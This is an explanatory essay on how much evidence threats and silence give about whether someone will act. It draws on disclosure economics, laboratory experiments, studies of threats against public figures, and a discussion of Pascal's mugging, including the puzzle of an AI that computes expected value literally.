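The reversers in the example never speak. That is a strange assumption about people who are ready to break your windows, and it greatly affects the result.

Suppose that reversers announce themselves as often as enforcers do, so half the time a reverser says "I will do X if you do Y". Suppose too that neutral people bluff with each kind of threat 0.4% of the time. You now expect one of the two enforcers and one of the two reversers to keep quiet. A silent stranger has a 0.101% chance of being an enforcer and the same chance of being a reverser, so silence gives you no reason to lean either way, whether it comes from one stranger or 999.

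If A now makes an ordinary threat and everyone else is quiet, the net effect of complying is about +0.2, the full chance that A is an enforcer. Five ordinary threats, with none in the other direction, would make it +1.0. To offset an ordinary threat you would need to hear a reverse threat, and in general

net effect of complying = 0.2006 × (ordinary threats − reverse threats)

Conservation of expected evidence holds whether reversers speak or stay silent. If one person among a thousand makes a threat, that gives you a reason to refuse if reversers stay silent and a reason to comply if they speak. You need to know something about reversers to tell which case you are in.

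Reversers should usually be about as talkative as enforcers, because the difference between the two is partly a matter of labels. In the strike example, a man who will break your windows if you close is a reverser with respect to the demand "close your shop" and an enforcer with respect to the demand "keep your shop open". It would be odd if people on one side of a dispute were shy just because someone on the other side had spoken first. And a man who wants you to stay open gains nothing by keeping his threat secret, since you can't give in to a threat you haven't heard.

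There are exceptions. Someone who wants to hurt you more than to influence you doesn't need to announce anything. A rival gang may prefer an ambush, or may expect more trouble from the police than the first gang does. But you would need some evidence that this is true of the particular people involved.

### Why everyday threats don't cancel

For the silence of others to cancel a set of ordinary threats exactly, you must expect as many reversers as enforcers, and the reversers must keep quiet. Everyone must be reacting to the same Y with an equally bad X. Threats must also arrive at the expected rate, neither more nor fewer. (Other combinations of numbers could produce a tie by luck, but then you would have to know that yours was one of them.)

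We can see how much each condition matters by starting from the case of five threats, where the net effect is about zero, and changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | Net effect of complying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| There is one reverser per 1,000 people, not two | +1.0 |
| There are no reversers | +2.0 |
| Reversers speak as often as enforcers, but you hear no reverse threats | +1.0 |
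| Only 100 of the silent people will react to what you do | +0.9 |
| The harm a reverser would do is a tenth as bad | +1.8 |
| You hear one threat, not five | −0.8 |

Everyday threats fail most of these conditions. A mugger who wants your wallet cares a great deal whether you hand it over, and almost nobody else does. Few people would attack someone for giving in to a mugger. For most demands, the person making the demand is nearly the only one who cares about the answer, so enforcers greatly outnumber reversers. In a dispute with two organized sides, the numbers may be closer, and reversers could even outnumber enforcers, but you would learn that by finding out about the dispute.

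The silent people are also reacting to different choices. If they had threatened you, one would have wanted your parking space and another would have wanted you to stop seeing his sister. If a man didn't threaten you over a parking space, that is some evidence about what he'll do if you park there, but none about what he'll do if you hand your wallet to someone else. He will probably never hear about the wallet, and if he does and disapproves, he is more likely to think less of you than to stab you.

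The last condition, that threats arrive at the expected rate, is hard to check. In the example, the expected rate is one threat for about every 200 people. If you receive a single threat in front of fewer than about 200 silent watchers, you have a reason, on balance, to comply, and if there are more, you have a reason to refuse. To use this, you would have to know how often enforcers threaten, how often neutral people bluff and how many people are watching. In a mugging on an empty street, there are no silent watchers to offset the mugger's threat.

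### When silence is informative

The calculation with a thousand strangers assumed that all of them had the chance to speak and that enforcers did so half the time. Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s, in which a seller knows how good a product is, the buyer doesn't, and the seller decides whether to tell the buyer.

The classic result, called unraveling, comes from Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and a seller can prove the number for free. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a 1, a 2 or a 3, and assume 2, so sellers with a 3 prove theirs too. The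 average of the remaining sellers is then 1.5, so those with a 2 also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak. A buyer who follows this reasoning should take silence as a sign of the worst possible quality, and in Milgrom's model buyers expect that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavorable to his product.

With threats, the unfavorable fact a silent person might be hiding is that they are harmless. A person making a demand wants you to think that defying it is dangerous, just as a seller wants you to think that the product is good. If making threats had no downside and speakers could prove them, every enforcer who wanted Y done would prove that refusal was dangerous, and every reverser who wanted to prevent Y would prove that compliance was. Only neutral people would stay silent. So when silence is as informative as it can be, it shows that B is neither an enforcer nor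 a reverser. That is a problem for step 4, which needs silence to be evidence against B being one and for B being the other.

Nobody can prove a threat in this way. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that the unraveling result relies on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) makes the more general point that unraveling fails when some speakers have no message that distinguishes them from everyone else. An enforcer usually has no such message, because a bluffer can say the same words.

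Bluffing, however, does little to weaken the evidence from silence, which depends mainly on how often real enforcers keep quiet. If neutral people in the example never bluffed, the chance that someone who makes a threat is an enforcer would rise from 20% to 100%, but the chance that a silent stranger is an enforcer would fall only from 0.1005% to 0.1001%.

An enforcer might stay silent because speaking is risky. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), reviewing the literature on disclosure, notes that sellers whose quality is below some threshold will keep quiet if disclosure costs enough. The cost has to be substantial, though. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible unless some people would end up worse off, after paying the cost, than if they had revealed the worst possible news for free. A threat can bring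 the police, a counter-threat, or a reputation as a thug. An enforcer who wants Y only a little may decide that asking for it isn't worth the risk, so that enforcer's silence should not reassure you.

A silent person may also have had nothing to say, or no way to say it. The economist Ronald Dye analyzed the seller's version of this in 1985. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test of the product sometimes produces no clear result, so a seller who knows that the product is bad can keep quiet and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) has a similar case involving hedge funds. Investors don't know how long a fund has been trading, so a fund with poor early returns can show only its later ones and pass for a younger fund. Unraveling fails because a young fund can't prove that it has no earlier returns.

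This last problem is the most important one for silent strangers, most of whom have never heard of you or of Y. A formula in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) is useful for measuring its effect. A forecaster has made a prediction, and a colleague has privately made one too. If they agree, the forecaster hears about it with probability α. If they disagree, the forecaster never hears. Let *q* be the probability that the colleague is right. The likelihood ratio of silence, for the hypothesis that the forecaster is right, is

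(1 − *q*α) / (1 − (1 − *q*)α)

If nobody ever reports agreement, α is 0 and the ratio is 1, so silence is not evidence either way. With *q* at 80%, the ratio falls to 0.67 if the forecaster learns of half of the agreements and to 0.25 if the forecaster learns of all of them. Silence is stronger evidence when the forecaster would have been more likely to learn of an agreement.

The same reasoning works for B. The likelihood ratio of B's silence is the chance that an enforcer would have kept quiet divided by the chance that a non-enforcer would have, which is about 0.5 in the original example. If only one stranger in ten had the opportunity to threaten you, whatever their type, enforcers would keep quiet 95% of the time. The ratio would then be about 0.95, and silence would lower the chance that a stranger is an enforcer only from 0.2% to 0.19%.

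In the earlier example, one person in a crowd of a thousand threatens you, everyone is watching, and reversers never speak. The net effect of complying was −0.8 when everyone could have threatened you, but it is +0.1 when only one in ten could have. The crowd is equally quiet in both cases and will react to your choice in the same way. The only difference is how much you could expect to hear from them. The extreme case is when B is asleep, because B then has no chance to speak and B's silence gives you no evidence.

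### How well people read silence

In laboratory games, people tend to infer too little from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests the unraveling result with a simple game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or leaves a blank, and a receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the truth. According to the unraveling argument, senders should reveal any number above 1, so receivers should assume that a blank means 1.

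Instead, senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank when they got no repeated feedback about the results. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average, and senders who expected to gain more from a blank withheld more. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes the receivers' mistake as partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and whether the sender discloses it.

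Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, repeated the no-feedback version of the game at the University of Nottingham with 303 people, using an earlier draft of the study by Jin and colleagues. Each sender faced two receivers, and everyone played 30 rounds. In the basic version, this is how often senders revealed each number:

| Secret number | How often senders revealed it |
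|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 90% |

Receivers knew that a blank was bad news but underestimated how bad. The average number behind a blank was 1.96, and receivers guessed 2.26 on average. Someone who ignored the blank would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, so receivers went about 70% of the way from ignoring silence to reading it correctly.

Montero and Sheth tried two ways of helping the receivers. In one version, the two receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing. In another, the secret number became a restaurant's food hygiene rating, which British students are used to seeing in some windows and not others. Neither change made a significant difference to the guesses, which averaged 2.23 with chat and 2.19 with restaurants, against true averages of 1.96 and 1.82. The overestimate in the chat version is no longer statistically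 significant after correcting for an uneven draw of numbers, so the evidence there is weaker. Receivers guessed slightly lower in later rounds.

Senders made mistakes too. A sender with a 3 could get a guess of 3 by revealing it, while leaving a blank brought an average guess of about 2.3. More than a third of the senders with a 3 left a blank anyway, and a perfectly suspicious receiver who always guessed 1 would have been wrong about them. The right reading of a blank depends on what senders actually do, which is also why the running example needs a figure for how often enforcers keep quiet.

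*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in a larger experiment, with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and drew some lettered balls from it. Red urns contained more As and yellow urns more Ds. The sender then showed the receiver some of the balls, hoping to persuade them that the urn was red. In the simplest version, with one ball drawn, senders showed it 66% of the time, whereas theory predicts at least 78%. Receivers were too optimistic in every version of the game.

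When senders could draw ten balls and show one, they always showed one, and it was usually an A. But a single A means much less if the sender picked it out of ten. Receivers were more skeptical of the same ball when the sender had more to choose from, but not skeptical enough. A hearer who notices one threat and forgets about the 999 people who made none has a similar problem. Agent A's threat is just as good evidence about agent A in a large crowd as in a small one, but it is a poorer guide to how dangerous the whole crowd is.

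Silence was easier to interpret in these experiments than it is in real life, because receivers knew that the sender had something to reveal and had decided not to. A person who hasn't threatened you may not have considered it. The experiments also involved no threats, so the 70% figure may not carry over. If it did, hearers would tend to think silent people slightly more dangerous than they are. The five-step argument makes a different and larger mistake. It is right that silence makes B less likely to punish refusal, but it then adds a danger on the other side for which silence is almost no evidence.

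How people should read B's silence also depends on what they already believe about B. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public clue to the sender's secret number. When the clue was favorable, senders disclosed less, and receivers who saw no disclosure guessed closer to the clue. Someone with a frightening reputation is like a sender with a favorable clue, because people are already afraid and a threat would add little. Suppose you think there's a 50% chance that the local gang boss is an enforcer, and that enforcers as well known as he is make threats only 10% of the time. If bosses who aren't enforcers never make threats, his silence lowers the chance only to about 47%.

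## How well threats predict action

The gang boss's silence was weak evidence because men with his reputation rarely threaten anyone. The strength of a spoken threat as evidence also depends on who chooses to make threats. In the running example, a threat had a likelihood ratio of about 125 only because enforcers threatened half the time and neutral people almost never did. Those rates are fictional, but economists have worked out how such rates change when people choose their words to get what they want, and psychologists have compared real people who made threats with people who didn't.

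### When threats are free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies messages that cost nothing to send and that the hearer can't check, which economists call cheap talk. In its main example, a sender who knows a number between 0 and 1 sends a message about it, and the hearer then picks an action. The hearer wants the action to match the number, and the sender wants it to be somewhat higher. If hearers took the message literally, senders would exaggerate, so hearers can't take it literally. Some information still gets through if the two sides want nearly the same thing. When the sender wants the action to be 0.1 above the number, the message can convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the message conveys nothing.

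People who make threats usually want something very different from what their listeners want. Suppose 1,000 people would all like you to do Y. 100 are enforcers, who always threaten you, and the other 900 are neutral. The table shows how well a threat predicts action as more of the neutral people bluff.

| Share of neutral people who bluff | Likelihood ratio of a threat | Chance that someone who threatens is an enforcer |
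|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 91.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 52.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 18.2% |
| 89% | 1.1 | 11.1% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row everyone threatens you, so you were certain to hear a threat, and hearing it can't change your estimate of what the speaker will do if you refuse. It does show that the speaker wants Y, since people who don't care about Y have no reason to demand it.

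How many neutral people bluff, and so which row of the table applies, depends on how bad X is. If X would hurt you twice as much as doing Y, giving in is worthwhile when the person threatening you has more than a 50% chance of being an enforcer. As long as the chance is higher than that, people give in to threats, and a neutral person who has kept quiet can gain by starting to bluff. Neutral people no longer gain by starting to bluff once 100 of the 900 are doing it, when a threat still has a likelihood ratio of 9.

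If X would hurt you nine times as much as doing Y, it is worth giving in even when the chance that the agent will carry out X is only 1 in 9. Bluffing therefore works until 800 of the 900 agents who wouldn't carry out the threat are making it. At that point, a threat raises the chance that an agent would do X from 10% to 11%. So when there is no penalty for bluffing, a more frightening threat is weaker evidence, because it works on people who hardly believe it and attracts more bluffers as a result.

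This calculation assumes that bluffers never get caught. A stranger who writes one letter doesn't have to worry about losing credibility, but someone who deals with the same people every week may lose all of it after one empty threat, and so has a good reason not to bluff.

### Threats that are costly or hard to undo

A threat can be better evidence if making it has a downside. Suppose that threatening you carries a risk of arrest that anyone would pay $30 to avoid, and that Y is worth $50 to an enforcer but only $20 to a neutral person. Even if you are sure to give in, a neutral person who bluffs ends up $10 worse off, so only enforcers make threats. The risk separates the two types because enforcers want Y more. If Y were worth $50 to both types, the same risk would deter neither, and a risk they would pay $60 to avoid would deter both.

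Schelling was particularly interested in threats that are hard to take back. In *The Art of Commitment*, he discusses the American garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. But an attack would have killed American soldiers, and it would then have been very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

A commitment of this kind can turn a neutral agent into an enforcer. Suppose a man who would never normally break your windows gives his brother $10,000, and tells him to keep it if you refuse and the windows are still in one piece the next morning. The man now has a strong reason to carry out his threat. If you know about the arrangement, you should take him seriously even if almost nobody in town was an enforcer to begin with. Conservation of expected evidence still holds, because your earlier estimate should have allowed for the chance that he would bind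 himself like this. (Hearers can commit themselves too, for instance to refusing all threats.)

### When the speaker designs the evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a sender who chooses in advance how informative a message will be and can't lie about the result. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose chance of guilt is at least 50%. If the prosecutor's investigations always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. It implicates 60% of defendants, and because half of those implicated are guilty, the judge convicts them all.

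The judge is reasoning correctly. He knows how the investigation works, and his beliefs average out to the 30% he started with, because he ends up at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. The prosecutor can choose how the judge's beliefs spread around that average but can't change the average.

A gang could do the same with its debt collectors. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 collectors are enforcers and the rest are neutral, and shopkeepers pay anyone with at least a 20% chance of being an enforcer. If the collectors all look alike, the chance is 10% and nobody pays. So the gang gives red jackets to all 100 enforcers and to 400 of the others. Each collector in a red jacket now has a 20% chance of being an enforcer, so all 500 get paid. If the gang handed out any more jackets, the chance would fall below 20% and shopkeepers would stop paying. The gang also has to guard the jackets, since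 the other 500 collectors would like to borrow them.

Here a shopkeeper who meets a collector without a jacket can be sure that the man is harmless. Step 3 of the five-step argument holds because the shopkeeper understands the scheme, which covers both wearing a red jacket and not wearing one. But a missing jacket gives the shopkeeper no reason to think that the man would punish him for paying somebody else.

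### What attackers had said beforehand

In these models, a threat can be strong evidence that someone will act or no evidence at all, so we need data on real people to know how well threats predict action. The US Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project examined all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or approached one in order to attack, between 1949 and 1996. Fewer than a tenth of them had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) describes the project, and *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts* (Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues) applies its findings to the protection of judges.

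Vossekuil and colleagues call it a myth that people who make explicit threats are the most likely to attack. The share of attackers who had made threats can't establish this alone, because someone who receives a threat wants to know how many people who make threats go on to attack. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, ten people attack, one of whom had threatened the target, and 1,000 others make threats but never attack. A person who makes a threat there has a 1 in 1,001 chance of attacking, about 11,000 times the chance for a person who doesn't. The project studied only attackers, so it can't show how often other people make threats. Without that rate, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for a threat.

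More than 90% of attackers sent no direct threat, and at most 100% of harmless people send none. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore more than 0.9, so the absence of a threat can't lower the odds that someone is an attacker by as much as a tenth. In the running example, by contrast, silence roughly halved the chance that a stranger was an enforcer.

Two-thirds of these attackers had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack, often to friends, relatives or colleagues, or in a diary. They had little use for a conditional threat, because their motives included becoming famous, avenging a wrong and getting themselves killed, and the target couldn't easily have granted any of these by doing Y. Many of them were probably the type that does X whatever the target does.

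The figure may also understate how dangerous threats are. Vossekuil and colleagues point out that a prompt response to a threat may have prevented some attacks, and the people it stopped would not be among the 83.

### Letters to Congress and to Hollywood

To get a likelihood ratio, you need to compare people who acted with people who didn't. Dietz and Martell (1989), in *Mentally Disordered Offenders in Pursuit of Celebrities and Politicians*, made this comparison using disturbing letters from the archives of the US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, and Gavin de Becker, a security consultant to celebrities. Since assassinations are too rare to predict, they asked which letter writers would try to meet the public figure in person.

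They used Capitol Police files on 43 writers who had approached a member of Congress and 43 who hadn't. They counted any offer to do harm as a threat, however implausible, and included curses. The percentages in the table are theirs, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from the underlying counts.

| Type of threat | Approached | Did not approach | Likelihood ratio of making it | Likelihood ratio of not making it |
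|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any threat | 33% | 84% | 0.39 | 4.1 |
| Direct | 16% | 40% | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| Veiled | 21% | 49% | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 19% | 40% | 0.47 | 1.3 |

A writer who threatened a member of Congress was therefore less likely to turn up in person than one who made no threat. *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Members of the United States Congress* (1991), the journal article on the same letters, reports that this held for every type of threat and every kind of harm threatened.

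You can calculate these ratios even though the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers from each group, because each percentage describes one group on its own and doesn't depend on that group's share of the whole archive. But 43 people is a small group. For conditional threats, the counts are 8 approachers and 17 non-approachers, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.23 to 0.97. The ratio for threats of any kind is more precise, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.61.

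Dietz, Matthews and colleagues (1991), in *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Hollywood Celebrities*, by contrast, compared 107 writers who had approached a celebrity with 107 who hadn't and found no association between threats and approaches, whatever the type or number of threats. A threat to a celebrity therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of an approach. Cheap talk would also produce a ratio of about 1, but it probably isn't the explanation here, because more than half of the writers in the two archives had disordered thinking and few seem to have been calculating bluffers.

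One detail in the Congress data fits the idea that threats are weaker evidence when they are less risky to make. An anonymous death threat carries less risk of arrest than a signed one, and 19% of non-approachers had sent an anonymous death threat, compared with 2% of approachers. But this could also be because the police may never connect an anonymous writer with his letter if he later visits the Capitol.

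### What a missing threat means

If people who make threats approach less often than other letter writers, then a letter without a threat should raise your estimate of the chance that its writer will approach. The size of the increase depends on how common approaches are. Dietz and Martell had no figure for Congress, but 12% of the people who wrote to celebrities tried to approach them. If the rate for Congress were also 12%, the chance of an approach would be about 6% for writers who made a conditional threat, about 15.5% for those who didn't, and about 36% for those who made no threat of any kind.

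This finding doesn't support the five-step argument, though it may seem to because the people who made no threat were the greater concern. In the argument, a threat is a sign of danger, and silence makes a person *less* likely to punish refusal. In the letters to Congress, a threat was a sign that the writer would not show up in person.

The non-threatening writers' approaches weren't responses to someone giving in to a demand, either. Dietz and Martell describe many of the people who approached members of Congress as troubled constituents who hoped for help. Of the approachers, 81% had written politely, compared with 41% of those who didn't approach, and 56% had asked for rescue, assistance, recognition or something similar, compared with 30%. Writers who saw the member as an enemy were more likely to send threats and less likely to come. The absence of a threat made an approach more likely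 because it was a sign that the writer wanted a meeting. This difference between two groups of letter writers doesn't suggest that anyone in either group would punish compliance.

None of the studies discussed here reports whether the public figure did what the writer demanded, so you can't tell an enforcer from a person who will turn up regardless, or whether reversers exist. Many of the writers made no demand that anyone could comply with. Half of the people who threatened members of Congress, and 29% of those who threatened celebrities, made no conditional threat. The conditions attached to threats against celebrities were often demands for personal attention.

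Even the people who made no threat had written letters strange or hostile enough for someone to refer them to the police or a security consultant. The comparison leaves out people who have never written to a politician, and their silence is still reassuring.

The records are also incomplete because staff didn't always keep the letters. Dietz and Martell could say only that between 23% and 88% of the people who approached a member of Congress had written before their first visit. The rest may have sent or delivered their letters during or after that visit, in which case the letters couldn't have predicted it.

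### Why the studies disagree

Later research has not settled on a single likelihood ratio. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* (James, Farnham and colleagues, 2022) reviews the studies of letters and approaches. Threats were associated with fewer approaches in several studies of politicians and in studies of the British and Dutch royal families, but one later study of Congress found no significant association. Among 271 people who stalked celebrities, those who threatened violence were more likely to approach.

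The largest study in the review suggests that counting approaches in place of attacks can be misleading. Scalora and colleagues (2002) examined 4,387 Capitol Police cases, 986 of which involved an approach. Direct or veiled threats of physical harm appeared in 31.7% of all cases but only 21.5% of those with an approach. These figures imply that about 35% of the people who did not approach made threats, so the likelihood ratio of a threat as evidence of an approach is about 0.62.

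Threats were involved in 42% of violent approaches, in which someone used or threatened to use a weapon or committed or attempted an assault. Since 31.7% of all cases involved a threat, the rate among everyone except the violent approachers must have been slightly lower. If the researchers counted threats in the same way throughout, the likelihood ratio of a threat for a violent approach is therefore at least 1.3. So a threat should make you think a violent approach is slightly more likely, even though it makes an approach of any kind less likely.

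The first of these ratios is probably too low. The sample included people who turned up without ever having written or called. Like B asleep on the other side of town, they had no chance to make a threat, and counting them as people who chose not to makes threats look more reassuring than they are.

James and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because each one mixed people with different motives. They followed 126 cases referred to a risk assessment company, leaving out anyone who had approached the public figure before communicating. In the whole group, threats had no significant association with approaches. Vague threats such as "you are going to be sorry" were associated with more approaches among 51 people with a grievance, but with fewer among 42 who wanted a relationship with the public figure. These opposite effects largely disappeared when the two groups were combined.

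Among the aggrieved, 11 of the 14 people who approached had made a conditional threat, compared with 19 of the 37 who didn't approach. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, versus 0.47 for the letters to Congress. In this group, the lack of a conditional threat was mild evidence against an approach, with a likelihood ratio of 0.44. The numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, but this is the closest the research comes to testing the kind of threat the five-step argument is about.

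The purpose of the threat also seems to matter. James and colleagues distinguished people who threatened to get something from those who threatened to cause distress. Aggrieved people who wanted something were more likely to approach. People who wanted to cause distress rarely approached, whatever their underlying motive, and made up 2 of the 40 who approached and 25 of the 86 who didn't. Someone who only wants to frighten you has done so once you have read the letter. James and colleagues suggest that the Congress samples contained many such people, which would explain why threats were associated with fewer approaches there. The explanation is plausible, but they tested many associations without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they advise caution about all but their strongest results.

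A hearer can also look at what else the person is doing. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened violence between 2015 and 2020. The three kinds of behavior that best distinguished those who later became violent were researching or preparing an attack, committing a first act of violence unrelated to the plan, and suddenly increasing activity directed at the target. Each roughly tripled the odds of violence. If you thought a threat had a 20% chance of leading to violence, and then learned that the person had been researching an attack, tripling the odds would raise your estimate to about 43%.

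Everyone in this survey had made a threat, so it can't show whether people who threaten are more dangerous than people who don't. The participants were volunteers from an online work platform who described their own past behavior, and 95% had some college education. A threat from a colleague with a grudge may have little in common with one from a street gang or a hostile government, and a likelihood ratio measured for one could easily be wrong for the others.

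## Threats with enormous stakes: Pascal's mugging

A rough likelihood ratio is good enough for a threatening letter to a member of Congress, because the police will probably respond in much the same way whether the threat makes violence 1.3 or 1.5 times as likely. But the room for error shrinks as the harm grows, and there is none left if somebody threatens enough people. The usual reply to threats on that scale is that paying is as likely to cause the harm as refusing, which is the same conclusion the five-step argument reaches, but without using the theorem.

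### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. If you refuse, he will use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate 3^^^^3 people and kill them. (In the film *The Matrix*, the everyday world is a computer simulation. The stranger claims that ours is one too, and that he has access to the computers outside it.)

The notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote arrows instead of carets. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows build a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation, so 3^^^^3 is 3^^^(3^^^3).

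The problem arises because such a number is enormous but very easy to describe. Yudkowsky considers a machine that uses Solomonoff induction, a method that favors simple hypotheses. The machine treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior probability for every extra bit in the shortest version of the program. If the stranger's story takes a million bits to write out, its prior probability is 2^−1,000,000, or about 1 in 10^301,030. But 3^^4, a tower of four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by that probability to get the expected number of deaths removes only about 300,000 of them. The stranger can also go from 3^^4 to 3^^^^3 by adding a few bits to the story. As Yudkowsky put it in a follow-up post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), physical scenarios can grow in size much faster than they grow in complexity.

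He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than give the stranger five dollars. But he worries about an AI that does the calculation exactly as its code specifies, with no sense of the absurd to stop it.

### Does refusing make the deaths more likely?

In the comments, Tom McCabe asked why keeping the five dollars should make the deaths more likely rather than less. For all he knew, typing QWERTYUIOP might cause immense suffering in some world outside ours where an AI has strange programming. He types it anyway, because he has no reason to think that typing it is more likely to cause the suffering than to prevent it.

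A commenter called Andrew similarly objected that Yudkowsky was making up all the numbers and yet insisting that the effect of paying had to be good. Andrew compared the stranger to a man with a bomb in a school. Giving that man five dollars might make him more or less likely to set off the bomb, and Andrew would leave the judgement to police who deal with such people.

Someone replied to McCabe that refusing is more dangerous because the stranger said so, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. But this is a fact about people, and the stranger claims to be something else. If he is an ordinary person, he has already told an outrageous lie for money. Nick Tarleton assumed less in his answer. He found it very implausible that the stranger's words were no evidence at all that the stranger would do what he said.

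This is where the comparison with QWERTYUIOP breaks down, since nobody had threatened McCabe over his typing. Call the stranger a wizard if he really has the powers. A wizard could be an enforcer, who kills the people if you refuse, or a reverser, who kills them if you pay. By Bayes' rule,

P(enforcer | threat) − P(reverser | threat) = [P(threat | enforcer) × P(enforcer) − P(threat | reverser) × P(reverser)] / P(threat)

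If the two kinds of wizard were equally likely before the threat, the difference is zero only if they are also equally likely to make it. A reverser might make the threat as a test or a cruel joke, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if reversers made it exactly as often as enforcers.

A commenter called Michael thought the two sides did cancel exactly. He argued that the reversed hypothesis is just as complex as the original and has the same evidence behind it. The claim about complexity is plausible, because you only have to swap "pay" and "refuse", but Yudkowsky would not grant it for QWERTYUIOP. If the shortest program in which QWERTYUIOP saves lives were one bit longer than the shortest in which it kills people, his machine would assign saving lives half the probability of killing people. McCabe asked how a calculation that starts with no data could arrive at a difference. It can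 because Solomonoff induction gets its priors from the lengths of programs, before any data come in.

Michael's claim about the evidence is harder to defend. The stranger made one of the two threats and didn't make the other.

Another commenter imagined a mugger who has threatened you before over small things and kept his word every time, and suggested that this record should tip the balance a little. The reply was that he is far more likely to have caught a brain disease that makes him lie than to have acquired power over reality. That is true, but it only compares the chance that he is lying with the chance that he has the power. Your decision depends on whether he is more likely to be an enforcer or a reverser, and his record of honesty still favors the enforcer.

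Andrew had also suggested that paying might have a negative effect. "Let the differential be negative," Yudkowsky replied. "Same problem." If a machine calculated that paying was slightly more dangerous than refusing, it would keep the five dollars, but it would also sacrifice all its other goals to prevent anyone from ever paying.

### How exact the balance has to be

Let p be the chance that the harm happens if you refuse, and q the chance that it happens if you pay. Ignoring everything else, you should pay if

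(p − q) × harm > $5

Only the difference between p and q matters. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes the same point about preventing an AI catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe, called p(doom), can be very high while the chance that your own action averts it is minuscule.

Suppose a vandal threatens to do $10,000 of damage, and you put p at 1% and q at 0.97%. The difference comes to $3 of expected damage, so you keep your money. You only need to show that p and q are within 0.05 percentage points of each other, not that they are equal. The table gives the corresponding margin for larger threats, with a life valued at $10 million.

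| What the speaker threatens | Largest difference between p and q that you can ignore |
|---|---|
| $10,000 of damage | 1 in 2,000 |
| One death | 1 in 2 million |
| 8 billion deaths | 1 in 16 quadrillion |
| 3^^4 deaths | 1 in a number with about 3.6 trillion digits |
| 3^^^^3 deaths | 1 in a number with more digits than the universe has atoms |

A person can judge that two chances are about the same, and that is precise enough for the vandal's threat. Nobody can judge whether they match to within one part in 16 quadrillion, and the last two rows require more precision than any conceivable measurement could provide. For those threats, you would need to know that p and q were exactly equal, and you could know that only if the two cases were identical apart from their labels.

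*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called Sanjay, describes such a case. In a land called Utopi-doogle, a prophet named Cassie, whose first hundred predictions have all come true, predicts that the land will probably explode. The inhabitants can save it only if they all stamp the correct foot at the same moment. If they all stamp the wrong one, they will destroy it at once. Nobody knows anything that favors one foot over the other, so each is equally likely to be correct, and a politician who campaigns for the left foot has no good argument. But if Cassie even glanced at somebody's left shoe, the chances would no longer be equal, and the mugger has given much more evidence than a glance.

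### Why would a wizard want five dollars?

The mugger's demand may itself be evidence against his claim. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, which adapts philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the story, the mugger promises Pascal a vast reward in exchange for his wallet. A being with such powers, they point out, would hardly bother with a wallet. The mugger's testimony therefore shouldn't make Pascal any more confident that he has them. The same suspicion applies to the claimant in the passkey example, who supposedly could ruin a company but wanted only 20 dollars.

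This seems right about the direction of the evidence. Suppose a wizard would demand five dollars from you with probability 1 in 10 billion, and an ordinary person would do so with probability 1 in a million. The demand then has a likelihood ratio of 1 in 10,000. If the chance that the stranger was a wizard started at 1 in 10^301,030, it falls to 1 in 10^301,034. The mugger can offset this drop with four more digits in the size of his threat, and he has trillions of digits available.

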